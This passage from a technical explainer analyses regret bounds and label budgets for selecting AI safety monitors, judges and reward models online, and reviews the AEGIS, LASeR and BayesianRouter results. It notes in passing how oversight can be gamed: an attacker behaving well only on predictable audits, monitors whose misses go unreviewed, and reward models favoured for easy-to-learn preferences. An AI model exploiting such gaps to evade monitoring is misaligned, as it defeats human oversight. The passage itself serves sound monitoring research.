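Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, prefers weighted majority as a model of scientific reasoning because choosing a hypothesis at random seems odd there. He also says that with the right β, its regret is on the order of sqrt(n ln N). That cannot be correct for yes-or-no verdicts, because the multiplier on L* in the formula stays above 2 for every β below 1, and the two monitors that always disagree still force a regret of n/2. But weighted majority may well be the better choice on ordinary data. In the table, it errs only on transcript 4, while a random draw errs 1.55 times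 on average.

### When nobody knows how many cases are coming

The best learning rate depends on n, and a developer who monitors a live system doesn't know n in advance. One remedy is to guess n, then double the guess and restart with equal weights each time the number of cases exceeds it. This discards what the rule has learned and worsens the constant in the bound.

A smoother remedy is to let the learning rate fall as cases come in. Two lemmas in de Rooij and colleagues give a bound for any rate that never rises. The first term becomes ln N divided by the final rate, and the second becomes the sum of all the rates used so far, divided by 8. With a rate of 2 × sqrt(ln N/t) in round t, each term is at most half of sqrt(n ln N), so the regret is at most sqrt(n ln N) after every n. For ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts, that is about 152 errors, compared with 107 when n is known in advance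 and a fixed rate is tuned to it.

Writers on meta-induction usually quote a looser bound on average regret, 1.77 × sqrt(ln N/n). In the same example, this bound is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 from the tighter derivation. Both bounds shrink to zero at the same rate as n grows.

### Why no rule can do much better

Suppose every monitor flags or approves by tossing a fair coin, and another coin decides the reference labels. Every selection rule then makes n/2 errors on average, because the monitors' verdicts carry no information about the labels. Each monitor's error total varies around n/2 with a standard deviation of sqrt(n)/2. When N and n are large, the luckiest of N monitors therefore makes about sqrt((n ln N)/2) fewer errors than n/2. So for any given rule, some sequence of coin tosses must produce at least that much regret.

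*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) showed that the two limits converge. The smallest regret any rule can guarantee is sqrt(n ln N/2) multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 as n and N grow. For small pools, the limits still differ. With ten coin-tossing monitors and 10,000 transcripts, the luckiest makes about 77 fewer errors than average, so the best possible guarantee lies between 77 and the formula's 107. For two evaluators, Thomas Cover found the smallest guaranteed regret in 1965. It approaches sqrt(n/(2π)), which is about 40 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with 59 from the general formula.

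The coin-tossing example also shows that regret does not always mean a missed opportunity. The luckiest monitor's lead of 77 errors is another example of the winner's curse, and a developer who had used that monitor from the start would have had no reason to expect that lead.

### Better bounds for easier cases

The worst case for exponential weights is a pool whose best member errs about half the time. If the best member errs rarely, a sharper calculation replaces the step from Hoeffding. When every loss is 0 or 1, the total weight in each round shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − (1 − exp(−η)) × m, where m is again the rule's loss in that round. This factor is at most exp(−(1 − exp(−η)) × m), and comparing the total with the best evaluator's weight gives

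L ≤ (ηL* + ln N) / (1 − exp(−η)).

This bound depends on the number of errors the best evaluator makes, L*, rather than on the number of cases. If the best of ten monitors errs 500 times in 10,000, a learning rate of 0.096 limits the rule to about 550 expected errors, while the worst-case rate of 0.043 guaranteed a limit of 607. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtain a regret of at most sqrt(L* ln N) + log₂(N)/2 with a related algorithm, which lowers the limit to about 536.

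*Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates the worst-case bound and the small-loss bound side by side, and notes that they come from the same algorithm with different learning rates. The right rate depends on L*, which the developer learns only at the end. AdaHedge, a version of exponential weights that de Rooij and colleagues developed, sets the rate from the losses as they arrive. Its regret is at most 2 × sqrt(L*(n − L*) ln N/n) + (16/3) ln N + 2. For ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts, this bound is about 80 errors if the best monitor errs 500 times and about 36 if it errs 50 times. If the best monitor errs 4,500 times, the bound is 165, slightly worse than the 152 of the simple falling schedule. AdaHedge is therefore a good choice for a developer who expects at least one decent monitor in the pool.

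Other data are easy because the lead stops changing early. De Rooij and colleagues prove that follow the leader's regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. In a round where the leaders stay the same, the rule's loss equals the increase in the lowest total loss, so regret can grow only when the lead changes, and then by at most 1. If the losses are i.i.d. and one evaluator has a strictly lower true error rate than the others, the lead changes only finitely often, and the regret eventually stops growing. This takes longer when the runner-up's error rate is closer to the best evaluator's. *From Many Models, One* (2025) applies follow the leader and exponential weights to models that forecast the economy, and likewise finds that follow the leader works well when the lead seldom changes and losses stay within a small range.

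Follow the leader, the simplest rule, does very well on i.i.d. data but very badly against an opponent. Treating it and exponential weights as two experts, and running exponential weights over them, would lose the advantage on i.i.d. data. The second layer has its own regret, of the order of the square root of n, which is much larger than the regret follow the leader would have had. FlipFlop, a rule by De Rooij and colleagues, instead alternates between the two. It starts by following the leader, tracks the excess loss from each mode, and switches when the current mode's excess loss grows too large relative to the other's. Its regret is within a constant factor of both follow the leader's regret and AdaHedge's bound.

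Some developers already have a monitor they trust and mainly want to avoid doing worse than it. Ortner describes a method by Sani and colleagues (2014) that pairs the trusted monitor with a general-purpose rule such as exponential weights. The method gives the trusted monitor almost all the weight at first, and afterwards adjusts only the general-purpose rule's weight. Its expected loss exceeds the trusted monitor's by at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 errors, regardless of the number of cases. However, over n cases it can fall behind the general-purpose rule by up to 2 × sqrt(n ln n) errors. Over 10,000 transcripts that is about 6 percentage points, so a developer whose trusted monitor is mediocre may stay with it for a long time.

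If the cases are i.i.d., a regret bound also limits the expected loss on future cases. The developer runs exponential weights over the 10,000 transcripts, picks a round at random, and freezes the weights from the start of that round. The frozen rule's expected loss on a new transcript from the same source is at most 1.07 percentage points above the best monitor's true error rate. Online learning theorists call this an online-to-batch conversion.

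### What the bound leaves open

A regret bound guarantees nothing about the rule's absolute error rate, its verdict on any single case, its performance relative to evaluators outside the pool, or its performance under any loss other than the one the developer scored.

The absolute error rate is L*/n plus the average regret, and the theorem limits only the average regret. A developer can compute L* once the transcripts are labeled, but L* for the next 10,000 transcripts could be anything from 0 to 10,000. Ortner observes that bounds of this kind are less about learning than about keeping track of the current best expert. That seems right, because the proof uses only the monitors' losses and would still hold if the monitors had never looked at the transcripts.

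A regret bound limits the total number of extra errors but not which cases they fall on. Suppose ten of the 10,000 transcripts are dangerous. Nine monitors approve everything, and the tenth flags exactly the ten dangerous transcripts. Exponential weights with the worst-case learning rate of 0.043 will miss 8.8 of the ten on average. Each miss reduces the weights of the nine faulty monitors by only 4%, so together they still outweigh the perfect one when the last dangerous transcript arrives. The regret is 8.8, far below the limit of 107. A learning rate of 2 would cap the expected misses at 2.7 by the small-loss formula, but to choose that rate, a developer would have to suspect beforehand that one of the monitors was nearly perfect.

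The comparison class contains only the monitors in the pool, so the bound doesn't help a developer find a better monitor outside it. Going from ten monitors to eleven raises the limit by only about two errors, though someone has to pay to run the extra monitor on every transcript. The comparison class also excludes mixed policies, such as switching from one monitor to another halfway through or using a different monitor for each kind of transcript. A developer can cover the second policy by running a separate copy of exponential weights for each kind. If the transcripts fall into 20 kinds of 500 each, every copy has a regret of at most 24, for a total of at most 480. The separate copies therefore have a better guarantee only if using the best monitor for each kind makes at least 373 fewer errors than using the best single monitor throughout.

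The choice of loss matters just as much. Monitor E, from the example of the rare dangers, caught two more of the ten dangerous transcripts than monitor F but made 198 more errors in all. If the developer scores every error as 1, exponential weights eventually gives E about one five-thousandth of F's weight. The bound on total errors still holds, but F is the wrong monitor for a developer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Scoring a miss as 1 and a false alarm as 0.001 would correct this, but the bound would then allow regret equivalent to 107 misses, even though the stream has only ten dangerous transcripts.

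## What if the truth is learned for only a few cases?

The regret bounds for exponential weights assume that the developer learns the reference label of every case. In AI oversight, developers rarely do, mainly because labeling takes so much time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per transcript, 10,000 transcripts take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. Users seldom provide labels, because they generally don't evaluate the responses they receive, as Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*. Some labels come late, for example when someone finds a flaw in an agent's code weeks after the agent wrote it. And usually nobody reviews a transcript after a monitor approves it.

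How much a delay increases regret depends on where the cases come from. Suppose each label arrives 100 transcripts late, so that the developer learns the first label just before transcript 101. If an opponent may choose the cases, the developer can run 100 copies of exponential weights and deal the transcripts out to them in turn. Each copy then has its last label by the time its next transcript arrives. With ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts, each copy judges 100 transcripts and has a regret of at most 10.7, so the total regret is at most 1,073 errors, ten times the bound without a delay.

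If the cases are i.i.d., one copy is enough, and the delay adds at most 100 errors on average. Weights last updated 100 transcripts ago do as well on today's transcript, on average, as they would have on the transcript right after that update. The extra errors come only from the first 100 rounds, before any labels have arrived.

### Seeing only the chosen monitor's loss

Suppose the developer uses one monitor per transcript and learns only that monitor's loss. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only the payout from the machine he plays. A developer who trains a language model with one of ten reward models is in a similar position, because nobody sees how the language model would have turned out with the other nine.

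Adding up the observed losses would penalize the monitors that the developer uses most, since they have more chances to err. Importance weighting corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability that the developer would choose that monitor. If that probability was 0.1 and the monitor erred, the error counts as 10. A monitor that the developer didn't choose gets an estimated loss of 0 for that case. The estimates are right on average, although any single one can be far off.

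Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", runs exponential weights on these estimates:

1. The developer draws a monitor with probability proportional to its weight.
2. The developer uses its verdict and observes its loss.
3. The developer divides the loss by the probability of the draw.
4. The developer multiplies that monitor's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss) and leaves the other weights alone.

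The regret proof changes in one place. The estimates can be much larger than 1, so the step from Hoeffding no longer works, and the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 replaces it. The price of reacting to losses becomes η/2 times the weighted average of the squared estimates, summed over all rounds. For a monitor with probability p, the squared estimate averages loss²/p. Weighting it by p cancels the division, which leaves at most 1 per monitor and N per round. The expected regret is therefore at most ln N/η + ηnN/2, and the best learning rate gives

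regret ≤ sqrt(2nN ln N).

For ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts, this bound is about 679 errors, compared with 107 when the developer sees every monitor's loss. The number of monitors, N, now matters much more because it appears outside the logarithm. But the proof also shows that the bound is smaller when the monitors are accurate. If losses are 0 or 1, the N outside the logarithm can be replaced in each round by the number of monitors that are wrong in that round. If the ten monitors make 6,000 errors between them, an average error rate of 6%, a learning rate of 0.028 lowers the bound to about 166.

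Developers can often avoid bandit feedback when they select monitors. If they learn whether one monitor's yes-or-no verdict was right, they know the correct verdict and can score the other nine monitors by running them on the stored transcript. The main obstacle is usually the cost of labels.

### Auditing a random sample

A developer who can label only m of n transcripts can audit at random, labeling each transcript with probability m/n. The developer uses each label to score all N monitors and update their weights, which stay the same between audits. Theorists call this label-efficient prediction. The choice of transcripts has to be random because an attacker who knew that the developer labels every twentieth transcript could behave well on only those.

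This method comes from *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004). *Prediction, Learning, and Games* proves that its expected regret over n cases, with N monitors and m labels, is at most n × sqrt(2 ln(N)/m). For ten monitors and 500 labels, the bound on regret is 0.096 errors per case, or 960 errors in 10,000 cases.

A shorter argument gives a bound half as large. On the audited transcripts, the method is exponential weights, so its regret is at most sqrt(500 × ln 10/2), or 24 errors. Since the developer audits every transcript with the same probability, the expected regret on all 10,000 is 20 times as large, or at most 480 errors (4.8 percentage points). The general formula is n × sqrt(ln N/(2m)). If the best monitor errs only 500 times in 10,000, the small-loss bound with a learning rate of 0.4 lowers the 480 to about 246.

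The average regret depends on the number of labels, not on the number of transcripts. A developer who spreads the same 500 labels over a million transcripts has the same bound of 4.8 points, or up to 48,000 extra errors.

No other method can beat the 1/sqrt(m) rate. The textbook's proof can be applied to a pool of two monitors, one that flags everything and one that approves everything. Each label is random, with one of the two possible labels slightly more likely than the other. For 500 labels, the more likely one has a probability of 51.1%. After seeing all 500, any method still has at least a 28% chance of choosing the worse monitor, which errs 2.2 percentage points more often than the better one. The expected regret is therefore at least 63 extra errors per 10,000 transcripts.

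All of these upper bounds are averages over the random draws, and a single run can be worse. The textbook also gives a bound that holds with 95% probability, but for ten monitors and 500 labels it allows 0.83 extra errors per case, which is practically no guarantee. Lowering that to 0.1 would take about 34,000 labels, more than there are transcripts. Most runs probably do much better than this bound, since its proof is loose at several steps.

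Auditing saves computation as well as labels. The developer runs all ten monitors on the audited transcripts and only one on the rest, which takes 14,500 runs instead of 100,000. Judging by the two bounds, 250 audit labels that score all ten monitors are as useful as 10,000 labels under Exp3, where each label scores only one monitor.

How many cases to audit depends on the burden of an audit relative to the harm of an error. If the two are equal, the number of audits plus the bound on regret is smallest at about 306 audits, where the bound is 613 errors. If an audit is less of a burden, more audits are justified.

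The textbook also describes a "lazy" version, in which the developer keeps using the same monitor until the next audit. The bound still holds if the cases don't depend on the developer's earlier choices. The lazy version has the same weakness against attackers as drawing one monitor each morning, because each monitor drawn stays in use for about 20 transcripts.

Reviewing a case before the agent's action goes through is more useful than auditing it afterwards, because the reviewer can also prevent the error. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can ask for the best choice on k of n cases before it acts, and that sees losses only on those cases. Its regret is of the order of n/sqrt(k) or n²/k², whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, 1,000 reviews among 10,000 transcripts give a regret of 316 if they come after the action and 100 if they come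 before. The learner makes no avoidable error on a reviewed case, so it reduces its regret whenever the best monitor would have erred there.

### When only flagged cases get reviewed

Many developers label only what their monitor flags, so they don't learn what it missed. Theorists call this problem "apple tasting". A packer can cut open an apple that looks rotten to check, but has to sell the good-looking ones uncut, and so never finds out which of those were rotten.

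Suppose 200 of the 10,000 transcripts are unacceptable, and the developer has two monitors, P and Q:

| | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable transcripts flagged | 160 | 10 |
| Unacceptable transcripts missed | 40 | 190 |
| Acceptable transcripts flagged | 90 | 0 |
| All errors | 130 | 190 |
| Errors that reviewers find among its flags | 90 | 0 |

P makes fewer errors than Q and catches 16 times as many unacceptable transcripts, but its visible record is much worse. A developer who runs one monitor at a time, reviews only the transcripts it flags, and uses whichever monitor has the best record so far will drop P soon after its first false alarm. The developer will then stay with Q permanently, because all of Q's flags are correct and nobody reviews the transcripts it doesn't flag. A monitor that never flagged anything would also have no visible errors.

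Incident reports have the opposite bias. They record the harm from actions that a monitor allowed, but not whether the actions it blocked would have done any, so a monitor that blocks everything looks perfect when judged on these reports alone.

One remedy is to run both monitors on every transcript and review whatever either of them flags. If P also flags Q's ten transcripts, this takes 250 reviews, which show 90 errors by P and 150 by Q. This is enough to rank the monitors, since they agree on the other 9,750 transcripts. But the developer would wrongly conclude that P catches every unacceptable transcript, because nobody reviews the 40 that both monitors missed. And if the pool contains a monitor that flags thousands of harmless transcripts, reviewing every flag takes too much work.

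The other remedy is to audit some unflagged transcripts at random. With Q in use, a 5% audit means about 500 extra reviews and finds nine or ten of Q's 190 misses. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 190 misses, give or take 60, which is easily precise enough to expose Q. Audits are much weaker when dangerous transcripts are rare. If there were only ten and Q missed them all, a 5% audit would have a 60% chance of finding none.

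*Apple Tasting* (2023) sets out the formal version of the problem, in which the learner gets feedback only when it predicts 1, the equivalent of a flag. The textbook's general method for partial feedback has regret of order n^(2/3) here. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives sqrt(n) as the best possible order and classes the problem among the "easy" ones with partial feedback.

Learning from a few labels is easy if the developer measures every monitor's loss relative to the loss of approving, because approvals then need no labels. A monitor that approves has a relative loss of 0 whatever the truth is. A monitor that flags has a relative loss of +1 if the transcript is acceptable and −1 if it isn't. The developer picks a monitor at random in proportion to its weight, reviews the transcript if that monitor flags it, and otherwise audits it with a small probability. On every reviewed transcript,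 the developer scores all ten monitors and divides their relative losses by the probability of the review. The estimates are steady when the monitors that flag hold a lot of weight, because reviews are then frequent. If those monitors hold little weight, the estimates are noisy but barely affect the weighted average loss.

The same calculation as for Exp3 then gives an expected regret of at most 2 × sqrt(0.72 × n ln N), provided the developer audits enough unflagged transcripts to keep any single estimate from growing too large. For ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts, auditing 1.8% of the unflagged ones is enough, and the bound is 257 errors. Without the reviews of flagged transcripts, those audits, which number at most about 180, would only guarantee a bound of about 800 errors.

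Even so, the bound of 257 errors is weak in this example. Approving everything makes only 200 errors, so a rule that never catches anything would satisfy the bound.

### Choosing which cases to label

Random audits use many labels on transcripts where all the monitors agree, and those labels can't change the ranking. A developer can do better by choosing which cases to label. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) give a method for deciding case by case whether to request a label, and prove that even in the worst case it requests enough labels to achieve optimal regret. In their simulation with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, the method used far fewer labels than labeling every case, with only slightly higher regret.

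Two papers from the autumn of 2026 apply this idea to choosing among language models by the quality of their answers. Neither tests it on judges, monitors or reward models.

*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding the single best model on a stream of prompts. All the candidates answer each prompt, and the method treats each answer in turn as the reference answer. Each time, it uses the current exponential weights to compute how much the candidates' losses would differ, and it takes the largest result. It multiplies this by a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, so that it collects fewer labels once one model is clearly ahead. The product is the probability of collecting a label, subject to a minimum that falls over time. If all the answers agree, the method collects no label. It divides the losses it does observe by the probability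 of collecting the label, as in random auditing.

The researchers tested the method on ten datasets with more than 130 models, drawing 500 i.i.d. streams for each dataset and budget. They report that it needs up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best competing method. That figure comes from SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, where the method found the best model in every run after labelling 17% of the stream, while the runner-up needed 60%. On a grammar dataset, the method needed 74% and the runner-up 74.5%. On five of the ten datasets, the method needed labels for more than 70% of the stream to find the best model in every run, although finding a nearly best model takes fewer.

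Wei and colleagues try to send each prompt to the model that will answer it best, so they measure regret against the best model for each prompt. This is much more ambitious than matching one fixed model, and it requires the strong assumption that each model's expected score is a linear function of the prompt's embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt. They also assume that the developer can go back and label earlier prompts. At regular intervals, their method labels the earlier prompt whose embedding adds most to what the labelled prompts already cover.

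With N models, m labels and n prompts, each described by d numbers, they prove that the regret is at most of order dn/sqrt(m), up to logarithms, if each label scores every model. If each label scores only the model that answered, the bound is sqrt(N) times as large. Both bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. In a test with six models, 60,000 prompts, 40 numbers per prompt and 10,000 labels, the second bound is about 59,000 without its constants, while the measured regret was 1,839.

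In the same test, a version that could label only the current prompt had a regret of 2,538 with 10,000 labels that each scored one model. Looking back cut that regret by 28%. When each label scored all six models, looking back made no clear difference with 5,000 labels or more, and with 1,000 labels it led to slightly higher regret (673 against 632). The paper's claim that its method consistently wins in that setting is therefore too strong.

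Regret was 1,568 with 20,000 labels that each scored one model, and less than half that with 1,000 labels that each scored all six. For language models, scoring all six means generating and grading six answers per prompt. For monitors, one reference label is enough to score the whole pool, so developers can get this fuller feedback for little more than the cost of running the monitors. They also keep transcripts anyway, so they can easily go back to earlier cases. Whether a monitor's error rate is close to linear in an embedding of the transcript is an open question. The researchers' simulations offer little evidence on this, because for at least one benchmark they created the simulated models by fitting linear functions to graded answers.

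Turrin and colleagues' method becomes simpler for yes-or-no monitors. If the monitors that flag a transcript hold a share s of the weight, the variance of the losses is s(1 − s) whichever label is correct. The variance is largest when the weight is evenly split and zero when all the monitors agree. For P and Q, the method would direct labels to the 240 transcripts on which they disagree, and never to the 40 unacceptable ones that both approved. A developer who also wants to know how many unacceptable transcripts every monitor misses has to reserve some labels for a random sample of those that all the monitors approved.

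## What happened when reward models, judges and safety classifiers were selected online?

Researchers have tried several of these selection rules on real evaluators. Each rule needs a signal to build a track record from, but human labels rarely arrive quickly enough, so three of the four systems described here used a substitute while they ran. One used a stronger language model's verdicts, and two used the training loss of the language model that the evaluators were helping to train. Any regret bound for these three systems applies to the substitute rather than to human labels.

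### Safety classifiers under exponential weights

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) used exponential weights to choose among three safety classifiers, monitors that label a prompt or reply safe or unsafe. All three were language models that the researchers had trained on conversations labelled by humans. Two were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier: a strict one trained to treat ambiguous conversations as unsafe, and a permissive one trained to treat them as safe. The third was a larger model, NeMo 43B.

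The best classifier depended on the test set. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the permissive version of Llama Guard had the highest F1 score (0.77, against 0.71 for NeMo and 0.68 for the strict version of Llama Guard). On the researchers' own test set, it had the lowest (0.76, against 0.89 for NeMo and 0.85 for the strict version).

In the online test, prompts from OpenAI's dataset of 1,680 examples arrived one at a time. All three classifiers judged each prompt, and the rule picked one classifier at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and used its verdict. GPT-4 then judged the prompt, and its verdict served as the reference label. The dataset has its own correct labels, but the rule did not use them. The learning rate was 0.05.

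In the plotted results, the exponential-weights rule settles on the best classifier almost from the start, but it adapts very slowly if that classifier later gets worse. The learning rate explains both behaviors. A classifier 40 errors behind the leader has about a seventh of the leader's weight, so the rule seldom uses it. If the leader then deteriorates, it has to make 40 more errors than the other classifier before their weights are equal.

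With three classifiers, 1,680 prompts and a learning rate of 0.05, the regret theorem limits expected regret in this test to at most 32 errors, or 1.9 percentage points. But an error here means a disagreement with GPT-4, which was only 89% accurate on a benchmark of critical safety risks where the three classifiers scored between 97% and 100%. The test also compares the rule only with the single classifiers, so it doesn't show whether a majority vote of the three would have done better.

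The researchers also tried a "perturbed" version, meant to switch more easily when a different classifier becomes the best. They describe it as adding a random amount to each weight after every prompt, but their printed formula adds the same constant every time, about 0.98 at their learning rate of 0.26. If the code follows the formula, each weight settles where the added constant offsets the shrinkage from errors, so it is roughly inversely proportional to the classifier's error rate. With error rates of 20%, 25% and 30%, the best classifier would hold only about 41% of the weight however long the test ran, and the rule would err on about 24% of prompts. Its regret would be about 73 errors after 1,680 prompts and would keep growing at the same rate, so the theorem does not cover this version.

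Because nobody can run every classifier and label every prompt indefinitely, Ghosh and colleagues propose alternating between two phases. In the adaptation phase, all the classifiers run and the rule gets feedback after each prompt, until its regret levels off. In the much longer compliance phase, only the best classifier runs, while a compliance team watches its performance. Then the cycle repeats, and the developer can add new classifiers or drop poor ones.

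This schedule saves labels but gives up the guarantee. Suppose the developer labels the first 500 of 10,000 prompts, then relies on one classifier for the rest. This is reasonable if the prompts are i.i.d. But if they change after prompt 500, the chosen classifier could be wrong on every remaining prompt while another is always right. Spreading the same 500 labels at random over all 10,000 prompts would limit the expected regret to about 331 errors even in that case. The compliance team would probably notice such a failure, but only if it checks some of the verdicts, including those on prompts the classifier called safe.

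### Choosing a reward model by its training loss

Selecting reward models during training is harder, because nobody labels the answers that the language model writes. *LASeR* instead scores a reward model by how well the language model learns from it. Its pool holds four reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard: Zephyr, Qwen1.5, Eurus and OLMo, each with about seven billion parameters. The method works through the prompts in batches of 16:

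1. LASeR picks one reward model for the batch.
2. The reward model scores 30 answers that the language model has written to each prompt.
3. LASeR forms ten pairs of answers per prompt and trains the language model to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair.
4. LASeR credits the reward model with the negative of the training loss, so a lower loss counts as a better record.

The main part of the loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs. For one pair, it is ln(1 + exp(−β(u − v))), where u is the increase in the log-probability of the chosen answer since the previous version of the language model, v is the same for the rejected answer, and β is a constant. This term is ln 2 (about 0.69) if the language model hasn't changed, and it falls as the language model moves towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. On reasoning tasks, LASeR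 adds a second term, which is smaller the more probability the language model gives the chosen answer. It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

LASeR picks the reward model with LinUCB, a bandit rule that takes the type of prompt into account. It represents each batch by a context c, a list of 4,096 numbers that the language model computes from the prompts. For each reward model k, LinUCB fits a linear function to the credit that the model earned on earlier batches. It then picks the reward model with the highest value of

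c·θ_k + α × sqrt(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c).

The first term is the credit predicted using the fitted coefficients θ_k. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant α. The matrix A_k is the identity plus the sum of ccᵀ over the batches that reward model k has handled, so the bonus is large for prompts unlike any the model has handled.

Suppose the context is always the single number 1 and α is 1. After a reward model has handled t batches, its prediction is its total credit divided by t + 1, and its bonus is 1/sqrt(t + 1). Reward model R has a total credit of 60 after 99 batches, so its value is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Reward model S has a total credit of 4.5 after eight batches, so its value is 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83. LinUCB picks S, even though R's prediction is higher. If S's credit stays at about 0.5 per batch, LinUCB goes back to R once S has handled about 25 batches.

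BayesianRouter, the system in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, starts with a router trained on human labels. Four small reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard were run on 50,402 pairs of answers that people had labelled, and the router was trained on the cases where one reward model was right and another was wrong. Given a prompt and two answers, the router predicts which reward model is most likely to rank the right answer higher. It turns each pair into a list of numbers and multiplies this by a list it holds for each reward model, which gives that reward model's score for the pair.

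During training of the language model, BayesianRouter picks a reward model for each pair by Thompson sampling. This rule treats each reward model's list as an uncertain estimate, so it randomly draws one plausible list per reward model and picks the reward model whose draw predicts the most credit. In the example of R and S, the predictions would average 0.60 and 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.33. The prediction for S would be higher in about 39% of draws, so Thompson sampling would use S that often, whereas LinUCB would use S every time until S's bonus had shrunk.

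BayesianRouter uses the lists learned from human labels as its starting estimates and gives them as much weight as about 50 observed pairs. Its online signal is again the training loss, and a reward model gets more credit if the DPO loss on its pair is below the batch average. People label nothing during the run, so the human labels affect the choice only through the starting estimates.

### How much the selection helped

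In its main test, *LASeR* trained Llama-3-8B on three benchmarks: StrategyQA (commonsense questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The table gives the trained model's average accuracy.

| How the reward model was chosen or combined | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model throughout, averaged over the four | 73.62 |
| Average of all four scores | 73.65 |
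| Average with weights updated after each batch | 74.05 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 74.74 |
| Zephyr throughout (highest on RewardBench) | 74.87 |
| Qwen throughout (best in hindsight) | 75.13 |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 75.41 |
| LASeR with LinUCB | 76.32 |

LASeR beat the top reward model on RewardBench by 1.45 points and the single reward model that was best in hindsight by 1.19 points. Regret uses the second comparison. LASeR beat the average of the four scores by 2.67 points, but that ensemble did no better than a reward model picked at random and kept throughout. Reward models score on different scales, so one with widely spread scores can dominate an average. The ensemble based on agreement avoids this problem, and LASeR beat it by 0.91 points.

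Some of these leads are small for the size of the tests. If exactly one of two trained language models is right on 10% of questions, the difference between their average accuracies has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A lead of 1.45 points is then probably real, but a lead of 0.91 could be chance. LASeR's accuracy on each benchmark varied by less than 0.3 points across five training runs with different random seeds, but all five runs used the same test questions.

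On open-ended requests from real users, with GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained with LASeR won 72.69% of comparisons against the one trained on the average of the four scores, but only 56.34% against the one trained with Zephyr alone. The larger figure is again due in large part to the weakness of the ensemble. With a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, and four reward models of similar size, the LASeR model won 54.44% of comparisons against the one trained with the best single reward model and 55.78% against the one trained with the agreement ensemble.

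LASeR also takes less compute than an ensemble, because only one reward model scores each batch. On GSM8K, training with the average of all four scores took twice as long as training with LASeR.

The gain on the reasoning tasks does not seem to come from matching reward models to prompts. When the researchers replaced LinUCB with Exp3, which ignores the prompts, average accuracy was 76.39%, slightly higher than with LinUCB. Replacing LinUCB's linear functions with a neural network raised accuracy to 76.83%, but training took about 70% longer.

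*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* then tested LASeR as a baseline, with different reward models and a different language model. In the next table, the first three columns are win rates against the language model before this training, as judged by GPT-4, and the last two are accuracies. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
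| Best single reward model on each benchmark | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Majority vote of the four | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter, online part only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter, human labels only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter, both together | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

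BayesianRouter leads on all five benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 7.5 points over LASeR and between 0.4 and 2.5 points over the best single reward model. MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, so the lead of 2.5 points there amounts to two prompts. The other leads over the best single model are also small, but it would be surprising for all five to favour the same method by luck.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* reports that LASeR did worse than both the best single reward model and a majority vote on every benchmark, which contradicts the LASeR paper's results. LASeR's selection algorithm, LinUCB, often settled on one reward model after a few batches and stopped exploring. The language model also went through the data only once, whereas LASeR's own researchers trained for ten rounds. Researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. At the least, LASeR's advantage over a single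 good reward model depends on the pool of reward models and the training setup.

### What a low training loss measures

A reward model can produce a low training loss without being accurate. If it always prefers the shorter answer, the language model can learn its preferences easily, so the loss will be low. The preferences of a reward model that favours correct proofs may be harder to learn, so it may receive less credit. On reasoning tasks, LASeR's second loss term makes this worse, because it favours reward models that choose answers to which the language model already assigns high probability.

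The BayesianRouter paper acknowledges that its signal might favour "easy" reward models, and gives two reasons for using it anyway. The first is that the router keeps trying other reward models, which changes the language model's answers until the flawed reward model's loss rises. This helps only if the router sends enough of the pairs to the other reward models. The second is that good reward models give consistent preferences, which lead to low and steady losses, but a reward model that always prefers the shorter answer is also consistent.

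Another test checked the signal against human labels. It replayed 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, rather than having the language model write new answers, and counted how often the chosen reward model preferred the right answer. A randomly chosen reward model was right on 84.48% of pairs, compared with 85.54% for LASeR's choices and 85.68% for those of the online part of BayesianRouter. The best single reward model was right on 87.65%. A router that learned from training loss alone therefore beat random choice by about one point and fell about two points short of the best candidate.

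Starting estimates from human labels raised accuracy to 87.92%, and online learning raised it further to 88.23%, a gain of about nine correct labels in 2,939. The full system got 17 more right than the best single reward model, but if the two disagreed on 150 pairs, chance could easily produce a gap that size. Most of the router's improvement over random choice came from the human labels.

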